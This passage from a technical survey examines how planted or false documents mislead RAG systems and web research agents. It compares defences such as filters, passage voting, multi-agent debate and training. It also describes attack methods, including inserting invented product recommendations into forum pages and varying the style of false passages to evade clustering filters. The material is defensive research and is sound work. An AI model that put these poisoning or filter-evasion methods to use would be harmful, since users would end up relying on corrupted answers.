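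Gemini adopted the false conclusion twice as often with three documents as with one, and its rate stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. It may have treated agreement between documents as support, or overlooked a single document more easily among its web results. An agent may also treat a document from the user differently from a page it found itself, so the difference between Gemini and the open agents doesn't necessarily come from the underlying model.

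Some agents' answers change little when a source looks unreliable. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a model that wrote each result to specification. When true documents were made to look as if they came from disreputable sites, an open agent called Search-R1 still answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly, the same as before. GPT-5-mini, set to high reasoning effort, ran out of its 100 permitted searches on 62.7% of questions, up from 32.0%. Search-R1's failure to respond to signs of unreliability did no harm here because the documents were true, but it would leave the agent unprotected if all the documents were false.

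### When the agent finds the false document

In the MisKnow-Agent tests, the position of a false document in a list of search results made almost no difference. The average adoption rate was 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. The stage of the research at which they appeared mattered far more:

| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
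| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote its report | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

An agent that finds a false document early can still find evidence against it, or collect so much other material that the document loses influence. This would explain why WebThinker resisted early documents better than DeerFlow but did no better with late ones. Late documents may also have had more influence because the model had read them most recently. The middle row is harder to compare with the others because its documents appeared only if they were relevant to one of the agent's later searches.

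Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found in *SafeSearch* that when they made an agent search exactly three times, an unreliable page did more harm in the third search than in the first.

An early false document can cut an agent's research short. *DRNOISE* gave agents 100 questions that they could answer only by combining several records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. It then added one false document that directly stated a wrong answer, such as a trade review naming another supplier. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. In a single run examined more closely, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. The share of questions for which it retrieved a complete chain of true records fell from 45% to 16%, although it always found at least one true record.

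GPT-5.4 did far better when it received all the records at once, in the test described earlier, so the search process caused much of the loss. Making the correct answer easier to find also helped. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a document that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 35.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, down from 84.0%.

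The tasks may explain why the two studies differ on early exposure. An agent looking for a short answer can stop as soon as it finds one, whereas an agent writing a long report still has other parts of the question to research.

### Models that recognise the falsehood when asked

All five checking models had judged every document in the MisKnow-Agent collection to be false. Three of these models later ran the agents and adopted the documents' conclusions. This suggests that the agents could often have rejected a document but did not check it during their research.

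The checkers' perfect record does not measure how well models detect false documents in general, because the researchers kept only documents that all five checkers had rejected. A document that fooled even one checker would have gone back for revision. The checkers were also instructed to reject any claim they could not find support for, which could lead them to reject true but obscure documents as well.

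Dong and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising an unreliable page and acting on that judgment. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to screen search results, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. Reminding the agent that websites may be unreliable had little effect.

The MisKnow-Agent researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. One added an instruction to the user's question, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to base important claims on primary or independent sources. The other gave the finished report to a second agent running the same model. It searched for evidence on each important claim, then kept the claim, corrected it, qualified it or removed it. These are the ranges across the three models:

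| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction | 37–57% |
| Report check | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction with the report check worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the adoption rate was 57% with the instruction alone, 58% with the report check alone and 62% with both. The researchers suggest that the checking agent searched the same contaminated results, found the false documents again and accepted them as support. Searching the same results is a weakness of the design, but with 100 tasks, a difference of four or five points could also be due to chance.

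### False text on pages that agents already use

The MisKnow-Agent tests add whole documents to the search results. Someone could instead add a false comment to a public page that agents already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) simulates this with 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps. It tests three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini.

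Between 17% and 23% of the pages these systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users create much of the content. The same pages often came up for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for instance, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 of its product-comparison questions. An agent may make many searches and still depend on a few pages that anyone can add to.

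The researchers intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for an invented product or service to one such page per topic, without changing the real web. The search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned it. The abstract describes the 38% to 51% as citations, but the results show they are mentions.

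In another test, the systems read full Reddit threads instead of short search previews. When the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invented name, even though the added text made up no more than 4% of the retrieved material. MisKnow-Agent required endorsement, which is a stricter measure than a mention, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

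The effect also depended on the topic. In the main test, no system retrieved the altered page for questions about weight-loss supplements. After moderators of a supplement forum reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test with a more varied set of 460 supplement questions. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of them and recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

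Blocking sites with user-written content stops this attack, and it lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that this score may miss the value of personal experience, which is often what people want from a forum. A filter that looks for unnatural wording did not work, because the added text was more fluent than genuine comments.

### More searches and fewer bad answers

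*SafeSearch* tested 17 models on 300 cases, with 60 each for misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful advice. The researchers added one unreliable page, written by a model, to five real search results. In agents that searched repeatedly, the page appeared only in the first search. A case counted as a failure if the answer contained the specific harm that the page was meant to cause:

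| Agent design | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | 90.5% | 18.9% |
| Up to three searches, chosen by the model | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| Several rounds of planned searches | 57.4% | 16.1% |

Without the unreliable page, the failure rate averaged 0.81% across all agents. Misinformation was the most harmful category overall. In the design with one fixed search, it misled GPT-4.1-mini in 96.7% of cases.

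The number of searches an agent makes seems to explain much of the difference between the designs. With a limit of nine searches and the freedom to stop earlier, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74.3% of cases when it chose its own searches and in 57.0% when it searched in planned rounds. When it had to use all nine, the rates fell to 36.7% and 46.2%, so it did better with the simpler design of choosing its own searches. Planning may therefore help mainly by keeping the agent from stopping too soon.

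### What the tests leave open about ordinary web use

All of these experiments put false text where the agent was likely to find it, so the risk in ordinary use also depends on how often real searches turn up equally persuasive false documents. At an adoption rate of 55%, about 1% of reports would be affected if such a document turned up in one task in 50, and 11% if it turned up in one task in five.

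The choice of cases also raises the rates. Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the unreliable page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which left 60 of the 318 drafts for misinformation. Some of their questions are about invented products, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap, so the real web has no accurate pages about them. They say their failure rates do not estimate how often agents fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues chose topics for which forums are a common source. They did not test how long a false comment would stay up before moderators removed it, or how long it would take to appear in search results.

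Results from open agents may not carry over to commercial ones. On the 176 questions in the forum study, user-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product, because that would have meant putting false text on the real web.

Dong and colleagues also collected 8,933 top search results for typical user questions, without adding any false pages. GPT-4.1 judged 4.3% of the results to be probable content farms, which are sites that mass-produce shallow articles to attract visitors. Shallow articles aren't necessarily false, so this figure doesn't measure how common false evidence is.

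In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without web search. Search changed its answers to 46 of them, and in most cases the model became more accepting of risky treatments. The answers were not scored against established medical facts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 46 changes were errors.

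## Choosing and checking a defence

A RAG system can counter false evidence in four ways. It can remove suspicious passages before the model reads them, limit how much any one passage affects the answer, help the model weigh passages against its memory, or use a model trained to do so. Each type of defence misses different kinds of false evidence, and many defences also spoil some answers that would have been right.

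### Filtering passages before the model reads them

A filter removes suspicious passages or makes the system decline to answer when search results look abnormal. The filters that need the least computation use only search scores. A passage written to match one question often scores much higher than the genuine passages retrieved with it, so these filters can flag an unusually large gap between scores.

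Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested such an alarm on PoisonedRAG texts. They set it to go off for about 1% of clean questions, in which case the system would decline to answer. The system retrieved five passages per question. These are the numbers of answers containing the attacker's falsehood that the alarm would have stopped:

| Question collection | One planted passage per question | Five planted passages per question |
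|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The alarm probably failed in the last column because planted passages filled most of the results, so their scores no longer stood out. A tester who tried only one planted passage on HotpotQA would have thought the alarm nearly perfect.

Other filters examine the text. TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings, because several texts written to support one false answer tend to resemble each other. It then prompts the model to resolve any remaining conflicts between the passages and its memory. RAGuard, a filter from 2025, looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for passages that match the question suspiciously well. It did best of the three defences that Xi and colleagues tried against their attacker who learns from the system's replies. With one planted document per question,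 it cut the attack's success rate from 58–86% to 10–16%, depending on the question collection. When they gave the attacking model more trainable parameters, the rate rose to 23–28%. Rewording the user's question before the search, a much simpler defence, left the success rate at 42–78%.

Attackers can also write false passages that evade a filter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, varied the style of the false passages for each question so that they resembled each other less. Their attack matched or beat earlier ones in most of the settings they tried, which included eight defences, and it gained most against filters that look for clusters or conflicts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that a defence that reads only the text is vulnerable because the attacker writes that text and so controls the signals the defence relies on.

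Several checks in sequence are harder to evade than one. *TRIS* (2026) describes a three-layer filter for systems that retrieve 50 passages. Across three question collections, the filter cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 64–87% to 3–14%. When an attacker paraphrased to get past one layer, turning on the final consistency check cut the success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%. The filter added 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long wait for a chatbot user.

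Changing the search method may help against some attacks. *RAGuard* (2026), a different system from the 2025 filter of the same name, reports that its planted passages almost never worked against a plain keyword search, even when they made up 30% of the corpus. But the study did not test PoisonedRAG, which copies the question into each planted text and so gives a keyword search many words to match.

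Most of these filters look for signs of an attack, so they are likely to miss honest mistakes. A shop page that lists the A17 because someone copied the wrong row has ordinary wording, an ordinary search score and no cluster of similar passages around it.

### Using the reputation of the source

A system can also judge a passage by where it came from. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared three ways of doing this on 611 claims for which Google had returned pages on both sides. They took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. One method dropped pages from unreliable sources. Another added credibility to the score that decides which passages reach the prompt:

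ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

Here β sets how much credibility counts. The last method left the ranking alone and gave the model a description of each source along with the passage. These are the scores when the model answered directly:

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Drop unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
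| Describe each source to the model | 68.0 | 73.1 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time.

Adding source credibility to the ranking made answers worse, probably because a reliable outlet may have published little about a particular claim. Ranking its page higher can push out the page that would have settled the question. Describing the source to the model avoids this problem, but the gain is only about two points.

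Weighting by reputation also requires a rating for each source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that weighting by source reduced the retrieval of low-credibility pages, but its corpus held only 120 health documents, and labels identified the low-credibility ones by source type. On the open web, many sites have no rating. When Ge and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing ratings, results did not clearly improve. *ReliableRAG* (2026) runs the same system once with ideal credibility scores and once with scores estimated by a model, so a tester can see how much of any failure comes from poor estimates.

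Even perfect website ratings would miss a false comment on a trusted forum, an error in a good newspaper, or an outdated government page.

### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary prompt, one persuasive passage can change how the model uses all the others. RobustRAG prevents this by showing the model one passage, or one small group of passages, at a time. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe how it works for short answers:

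1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
3. It discards the rare keywords. With the default settings and ten answers, a keyword needs to appear in at least two.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

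A passage that repeats "A17" twenty times adds only one to the count for "A17". But if three of ten passages mention "A17", that keyword passes the threshold too, and the model has to choose between "A17" and "A18" without being given the counts.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply takes a vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever those passages contain. The calculation first removes the lowest-ranked genuine passages, because planted ones would push them out of the results. Xiang and colleagues worked out similar guarantees for written answers by checking every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive. With ten passages, one of them planted, Llama 2 7B scored as follows on 100 questions from each set:

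| Question set | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Real attacks did less damage than RobustRAG's guarantee allows. On short-answer RealtimeQA questions, planted false passages succeeded 76% of the time against ordinary RAG and 11% against RobustRAG, which raised accuracy under attack from 9% to 64%. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

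The guarantee assumes that useful true passages outnumber false ones, and it falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages. It applies to test questions rather than live ones because calculating it requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages. It counts passages rather than independent sources, so five websites that unknowingly copied the same mistake would outvote four correct ones.

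Dahal and Xiong retested the keyword method in a harsher setting, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B. With one planted passage per question, the model gave the false answer on 38% of HotpotQA questions and 23% of Natural Questions items. With five, the rates rose to 71% and 57%, as expected when false passages form a majority. TrustRAG did much better, with rates of 10% and 3% for five planted passages. Its advantage may come from using the model's own memory, where the attacker can't plant passages. Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of both defences, so the original systems may score differently.

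Generating a separate answer from each passage also works poorly for some questions. "Where was the director of this film born?" may need one passage for the director's name and another for the birthplace. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts, but they tested only questions that don't need splitting. The newer *PRA-RAG* (2026) aggregates the embeddings of combinations of passages instead of separate answers. It reports 62% accuracy and 1% attack success for Mistral 7B under PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO.

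### A vote among ten passages

Suppose a search for the iPhone 16's chip returns ten passages. Five name the A18, three name the A17, and two don't mention the chip. A vote among the passages picks the A18, 5 to 3. Now suppose an attacker plants two more pages naming the A17. If they replace the two passages that don't mention the chip, the vote is tied at 5 to 5. If they replace two passages naming the A18, the A17 wins 5 to 3.

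Now suppose that four of the five false passages are one page and three paraphrases of it. A system that counts each group of copies once would reduce the false votes from five to two, and the A18 would win again. But true passages can also be copies. If four of the five pages naming the A18 repeat the same press release, they too should count once:

| How the system counts | Votes for the A18 | Votes for the A17 | Result |
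|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten passages | 5 | 3 | A18 |
| Two more false passages replace the silent ones | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Paraphrases of the false page count once | 5 | 2 | A18 |
| Copies on both sides count once | 2 | 2 | Tie |

The third row gives the right answer only because the system removed copies from the side that happened to be wrong. A real system can't detect which side is wrong, so it has to apply the same rule to both, as in the last row. Removing copies prevents a claim from winning through repetition, but it can't replace missing independent evidence. If the two sides tie, the system should search again or decline to answer.

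Finding the copies is also difficult unless they are exact duplicates, because paraphrases have to be matched by meaning. Contradictory passages can have very similar vectors, so a system that merges passages by similarity alone might merge a page naming the A18 with one naming the A17. Comparing the passages' answers as well as their wording avoids this mistake.

### Debate between copies of the model

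Voting selects a single answer, but some questions have more than one right answer. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MADAM-RAG that can keep both answers. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarises the answers and the reasons for them. The other copies then read the summary and may revise their answers. This repeats until no answer changes, for at most three rounds.

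They tested it on 1,000 questions from FaithEval with conflicting documents and one right answer each. They also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with up to three right answers, up to two false documents and some irrelevant ones. A reply counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one:

| Model | FaithEval: no documents | FaithEval: all in one prompt | FaithEval: debate | RAMDocs: all in one prompt | RAMDocs: debate |
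|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped all three models, but much less on RAMDocs, where they also had to deal with ambiguity and irrelevant documents. On FaithEval, GPT-4o mini scored lower with the documents in one prompt than with no documents. Debate improved on the one-prompt score by 17.5 points, but that was only 7.5 points above the score with no documents.

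In a further test, each question had two right answers, each with one supporting document, and the researchers added one, two and then three false documents. Debate gave the best results throughout, but it also got worse as the number of false documents grew. It also takes many model calls. With ten documents and three rounds, a single question can require 33 calls, 30 for answers and three for summaries.

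### Weighing passages against memory

The defences above mostly compare passages with each other, which fails when all the passages are wrong. The model's memory is another source of evidence. *CLEAR* cites a study in which memory and external evidence conflicted in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the external evidence in 52.6%, so always favouring either one would have given the wrong answer in about half of them.

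Another defence is to have the model weigh its confidence in its own answer against its confidence in the passage. *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, a 2025 ICLR paper, calls this goal "situated faithfulness" and tests two methods. In the self-guided method, the model reasons about which answer to believe. In the rule-based method, the model reports its confidence and a fixed rule picks the answer, much as *ClashEval* did with token probabilities. Self-guided reasoning worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with gains of up to 24.2% over just putting the passage in the prompt. The rule worked better for Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, though additional training in self-guided reasoning improved Llama's results by 8.9% on average.

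Comparing confidence helps when a model can answer correctly without retrieval and a passage contradicts that answer. It is less useful for recent or obscure facts, because the model has little stored knowledge to compare with the passage, and it can do harm when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer.

Telling a model to be careful takes almost no effort, but the effect varies widely. When Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the falsehood in a single planted passage rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. But in the experiments described earlier, similar instructions made GPT-4o and several research agents adopt fewer falsehoods. An operator should therefore test the exact wording on the model they plan to use.

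*CLEAR* turns the comparison into a procedure for medical questions. The system produces one answer from memory, one from a local collection of documents and one from a live search. If the live search contradicts the other two, the system checks whether the new evidence is relevant and reliable enough to overturn them. To avoid wrongly rejecting new evidence, it also checks whether the answer shared by memory and the local documents is out of date. If neither check resolves the disagreement, the system runs a targeted search on it. With Qwen3.5 9B, the best versions beat the strongest competing method by 11.3 percentage points on one medical benchmark and 13.7 on another. Both benchmarks test general medical question answering, so the results don't show how well the procedure resists planted evidence.

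#### Conflict resolution that favours the document

Some methods that claim to resolve conflicts have a different purpose. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *TruthfulRAG*, break the retrieved text into linked facts, such as "iPhone 16 – has chip – A18". They select chains of facts related to the question and measure how each chain changes the model's uncertainty:

Δ*H* = *H*(answer with the chain) − *H*(answer without it)

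*H* is the entropy of the model's answer, so a positive change means the answer is less certain. The method keeps the chains that raise entropy by more than a set amount, on the assumption that they correct the model's memory.

Favouring passages that contradict the model's memory, as TruthfulRAG does, makes sense if the memory is out of date and the documents are right. In tests with GPT-4o mini, the documents were clearly the better source. Average accuracy over four question sets was 18.6% without documents, 68.6% with ordinary RAG and 78.8% with TruthfulRAG. But if a false passage contradicts a correct memory, TruthfulRAG may select that passage and discard the ones that agree with the model.

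Entropy also measures how unsure the model is, so it can miss a change of answer. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model starts by giving the A18 a probability of 90%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. A passage that lowers that probability to 50% raises the entropy to 1 bit. A passage that lowers it to 10% leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits, although the model has switched its answer. TruthfulRAG would favour the first passage, even though the second is more convincing. An operator who expects false documents should test TruthfulRAG on them before relying on it.

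#### Judging the purpose of the evidence

Deceptive Intent Shielding, from *The Facade of Truth*, is meant for evidence that a model can't easily disprove. Before the main model rates a claim, a second model reads the evidence, works out what deceptive purpose it might serve and writes a warning. The researchers report that the warning made the main model's judgments more cautious and consistently reduced how much their fabricated evidence raised its belief in the claim.

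This could help with a polished fake report, which may contain no checkable error. But the second model would find no deceptive purpose in mistakes or old pages. A warning can also make a model distrust true evidence, particularly from sources with an obvious interest in the matter. For example, Apple's product page is meant to sell phones, but it is still the best source on which chip the iPhone 16 has. A fair test would therefore show the warning system true and false evidence from equally self-interested sources.

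### Training the model to judge its sources

Training can make a model better at weighing sources without adding steps at answer time. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method based on reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and learns from rewards. The model answers each training question both with and without retrieved text, and comparing the rewards teaches it when to use the text and when to ignore it. The method also favours answers from memory, because a model used to following documents would otherwise seldom try them. Knowledgeable-R1 beat the best competing methods by 22.89% when the retrieved text contradicted the facts, and did no worse when the text was fully accurate.

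The second result matters as much as the first because training can easily push a model too far in one direction. For example, training T5 on swapped passages made it disregard its memory.

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They added short claims to multiple-choice questions and attributed them to a user or a document. When a model's own answer was wrong and the claim was right, models accepted the claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the question set and source. When the model's answer was right and the claim was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers call a model "selective" if it accepts right claims and rejects wrong ones at least half the time in each situation, and "impressionable"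 if it accepts right claims but usually accepts wrong ones too. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable.

They then fine-tuned models on examples that mixed right and wrong claims from users and documents, and report that the models became significantly better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. The mixture matters because a model trained only on false documents could learn to ignore all documents. The claims were short and lacked the invented studies and expert quotations that make some false passages persuasive, so the improvement may not carry over to longer evidence.

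An operator cannot train a model that is available only through a company's interface with no fine-tuning option. Operators who can train their model have to repeat the training and the tests whenever they change models.

### Testing more than resistance to attacks

A defence can score well against false passages by making the model stubborn. To detect this, a tester needs four kinds of prompt:

| Passages | Example | What a good system does |
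|---|---|---|
| Clean | The model remembers the A18, and the passages name the A18 | Answers A18 |
| False | The model remembers the A18, and the passages name the A17 | Answers A18 or declines |
| Mixed | The model remembers the A18, and the passages disagree | Answers A18 |
| Correctly updated | The model remembers the A17, and the passages name the A18 | Changes its answer to A18 |

Only the last row, which measures what *ClashEval* calls prior bias, would expose a model that ignored every passage.

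*ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks that disguise false passages as updates. The passages describe an invented change in the facts and cite supposedly independent authorities for it. A defence that rejected every reported change would also reject genuine updates, so the tester should include true and false updates written in the same style. If the defence can't tell them apart, the system needs to check a source outside the text, such as the publisher's own records.

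Comparing totals can hide errors that the defence itself causes. Dahal and Xiong kept four answers to every question, with clean and poisoned passages and with the defence on and off. They then counted how many false answers the defence prevented and how many it introduced:

net reduction = false answers prevented − false answers introduced

The measured benefit of a defence can depend on how replies are scored. One test of TrustRAG used 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, and counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a successful attack. By that count, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers and introduced 20 others, for no net reduction. When the researchers read those 40 replies, they confirmed 16 of the prevented answers but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14, the defended system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.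 When a language model was used to judge the replies, the number endorsing the false answer fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it.

When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched people's verdict in 64 of 69 cases, but the judge marked many other cases as uncertain. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it marked the correctness of 147 of TrustRAG's answers as uncertain, compared with 80 answers without a defence. TrustRAG may therefore avoid some false answers by giving vaguer ones. People should read a sample of the replies, including those on clean questions.

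Testers should also count the genuine passages that a filter discards. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the share of genuine passages discarded separately from the share of poisoned passages removed. A filter that discards everything would score perfectly if testers counted only the poisoned passages removed.

Finally, the attacker in the test must know how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues warn that a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and that better attacks have overturned many earlier claims of robustness. In a recent example, attacks on RAGuard succeeded more often when Xi and colleagues used a larger attacking model.

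### When a defence is worth its cost

Even a defence that works can do more harm than good if false evidence is rare. Suppose an undefended system answers 90% of questions correctly with clean passages and 40% with poisoned ones. With a defence, the figures are 86% and 75%. If *p* is the share of questions whose prompts contain poisoned evidence, the two systems do equally well when

90(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 86(1 − *p*) + 75*p*

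This gives *p* = 4/(4 + 35), or about 10%, where 4 is the number of percentage points lost on clean questions and 35 is the number gained on poisoned ones.

| Questions that meet poisoned evidence | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 83.8% |

At 1%, the defence would reduce the number of correct answers by about 36 per 1,000 questions. The break-even share depends heavily on how much accuracy the defence loses on clean questions. If it lost one point instead of four, the break-even share would fall to 1/36, or about 3%.

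The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a planted answer does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, perhaps because it sends a shopper to a fake store. The 35 points gained then count as 350, and the break-even share falls to 4/354, or about 1%.

To estimate *p*, an operator can take a random sample of real questions and check the passages that the search returned. If a careful check of 300 questions finds no false evidence, *p* is probably below 1%. But a random sample could miss an attack on a few questions, so the operator should also check questions whose answers someone would profit from corrupting. The share of poisoned documents in the corpus is a poor estimate of *p*, because PoisonedRAG showed that a few poisoned texts can be enough for an attack to succeed.

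The system could run a slow check only when the passages conflict with each other or with the closed-book answer. This would save time and avoid the defence's errors on many clean questions, but it would miss cases in which the passages and the closed-book answer are wrong in the same way.

### Matching the defence to the false evidence

Answering from each passage separately and then taking a simple vote has a clear advantage against passages that persuade through their style, because each passage counts once however confident or official it sounds. This works only if enough of the other passages contain the right answer. Outside ratings of a page are also safer than the page's own description of its authority. Published tests of these defences have mostly used one style of attack at a time, and none seems to have used the same false claim in instructive, formal and narrative versions. Nobody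 knows, therefore, which defence works best against the instructive style, which Su and colleagues found most harmful.

The best defence depends on how many false passages reach the prompt. A score alarm can catch one that stands out, and a vote can outweigh a minority. Removing copies helps when the false passages repeat each other. Once false passages form a majority and appear independent, the system needs evidence from outside the search results, such as the model's memory or a trusted database. Tests should therefore vary the number of false passages from one to all of the retrieved passages, because results with one don't reliably predict results with five.

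Small errors are the hardest to defend against. A passage naming the A17 looks much like one naming the A18, so filters based on wording or embeddings can't easily distinguish them. Comparing the passage with the model's memory can help if the memory is strong. When Gemini made that comparison explicitly, it caught many more swapped names but hardly any more shifted dates. Voting doesn't depend on the size of the error, provided the software counts close answers such as "A18" and "A18 Pro" as different.

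There also appears to be no test that varies the size of an error while one of these defences is running. A tester could give a model *ClashEval*'s altered pages with and without the defence to see whether it stops small errors or only the large ones that models already tend to reject.
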